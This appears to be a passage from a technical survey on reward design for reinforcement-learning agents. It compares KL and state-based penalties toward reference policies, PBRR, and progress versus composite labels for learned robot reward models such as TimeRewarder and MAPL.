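Designers can also leave a faulty reward unchanged and limit how far training moves the agent from a policy they trust. The KL penalty above does this, and it is common in training language models. In the near-miss example with scores of 0.95 and 0.9, a large β keeps near misses from dominating, but it also keeps successes rare, because the penalty restricts harmful changes and improvements alike.

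The penalty can be based on the policies' actions or on the states they visit, and the choice affects how well it works. A penalty on actions compares what the two policies would do in each situation. At the fork on the 100-metre course, a single different turn puts the agent on a path that the reference policy never takes. Most of the places it visits are then different, but its actions may hardly differ when averaged over the whole attempt. A penalty on visited states would detect this change. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties based on states often work better.

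Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the best-performing of these penalties with the uncorrected proxies in their four tasks, and PBRR did better. They attribute this to the reference policies, which were too weak for any such penalty to work well. An agent can't stay close to a policy that stops at 60 metres and also learn to finish. These penalties therefore suit agents that already complete the task fairly often and need only modest improvement. For an agent that rarely finishes, it makes more sense to use the reference policy for comparison, as PBRR does.

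### Distance labels or composite labels

A designer who trains a reward model must also decide whether its labels should measure only distance or combine several goals. To compare these options directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical reward models on the same clips, one with each kind of label, and count how often new agents trained with each model finish the task. None of these studies makes that exact comparison, though several come close.

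Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, trained a model to estimate how far apart in time two video frames are, as a fraction of the whole demonstration. The estimate is positive if the second frame comes later and negative if it comes earlier. At each step, the robot's reward is the estimate for the frames before and after that step, plus a reward for success. The estimate therefore measures progress made during the step instead of closeness to the goal. On nine of ten simulated tasks, robots learned better from this reward than from the detailed reward that the benchmark's designers had written by hand. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand-written rewards give too little guidance before the robot touches an object. But the experiment compares a learned reward with a hand-written formula, so it doesn't show how well robots would have learned from a model trained on the formula's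 scores.

Their experiments show the value of including backward steps. When the model saw only frame pairs in forward order, success dropped sharply on two tasks in which robots often fail to grasp an object, because the model counted failed grasps as partial success.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that robots learned faster from a reward model trained on progress labels than from one trained on success-or-failure labels. A five-point progress scale worked about as well as a continuous one. These results favour progress labels over completion labels when a model has to judge from video, even though the robot's true objective is completion. They don't show whether the progress score should include goals such as smoothness or safety.

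The legged-robot experiment in *MAPL*, described in the section on composite rewards, supports the opposite conclusion from *TimeRewarder*, because its learned reward for speed worked only in combination with other rewards. The tasks differ, though, because a legged robot has to keep its balance to make any progress, while a robot arm can open a drawer even if it moves clumsily.
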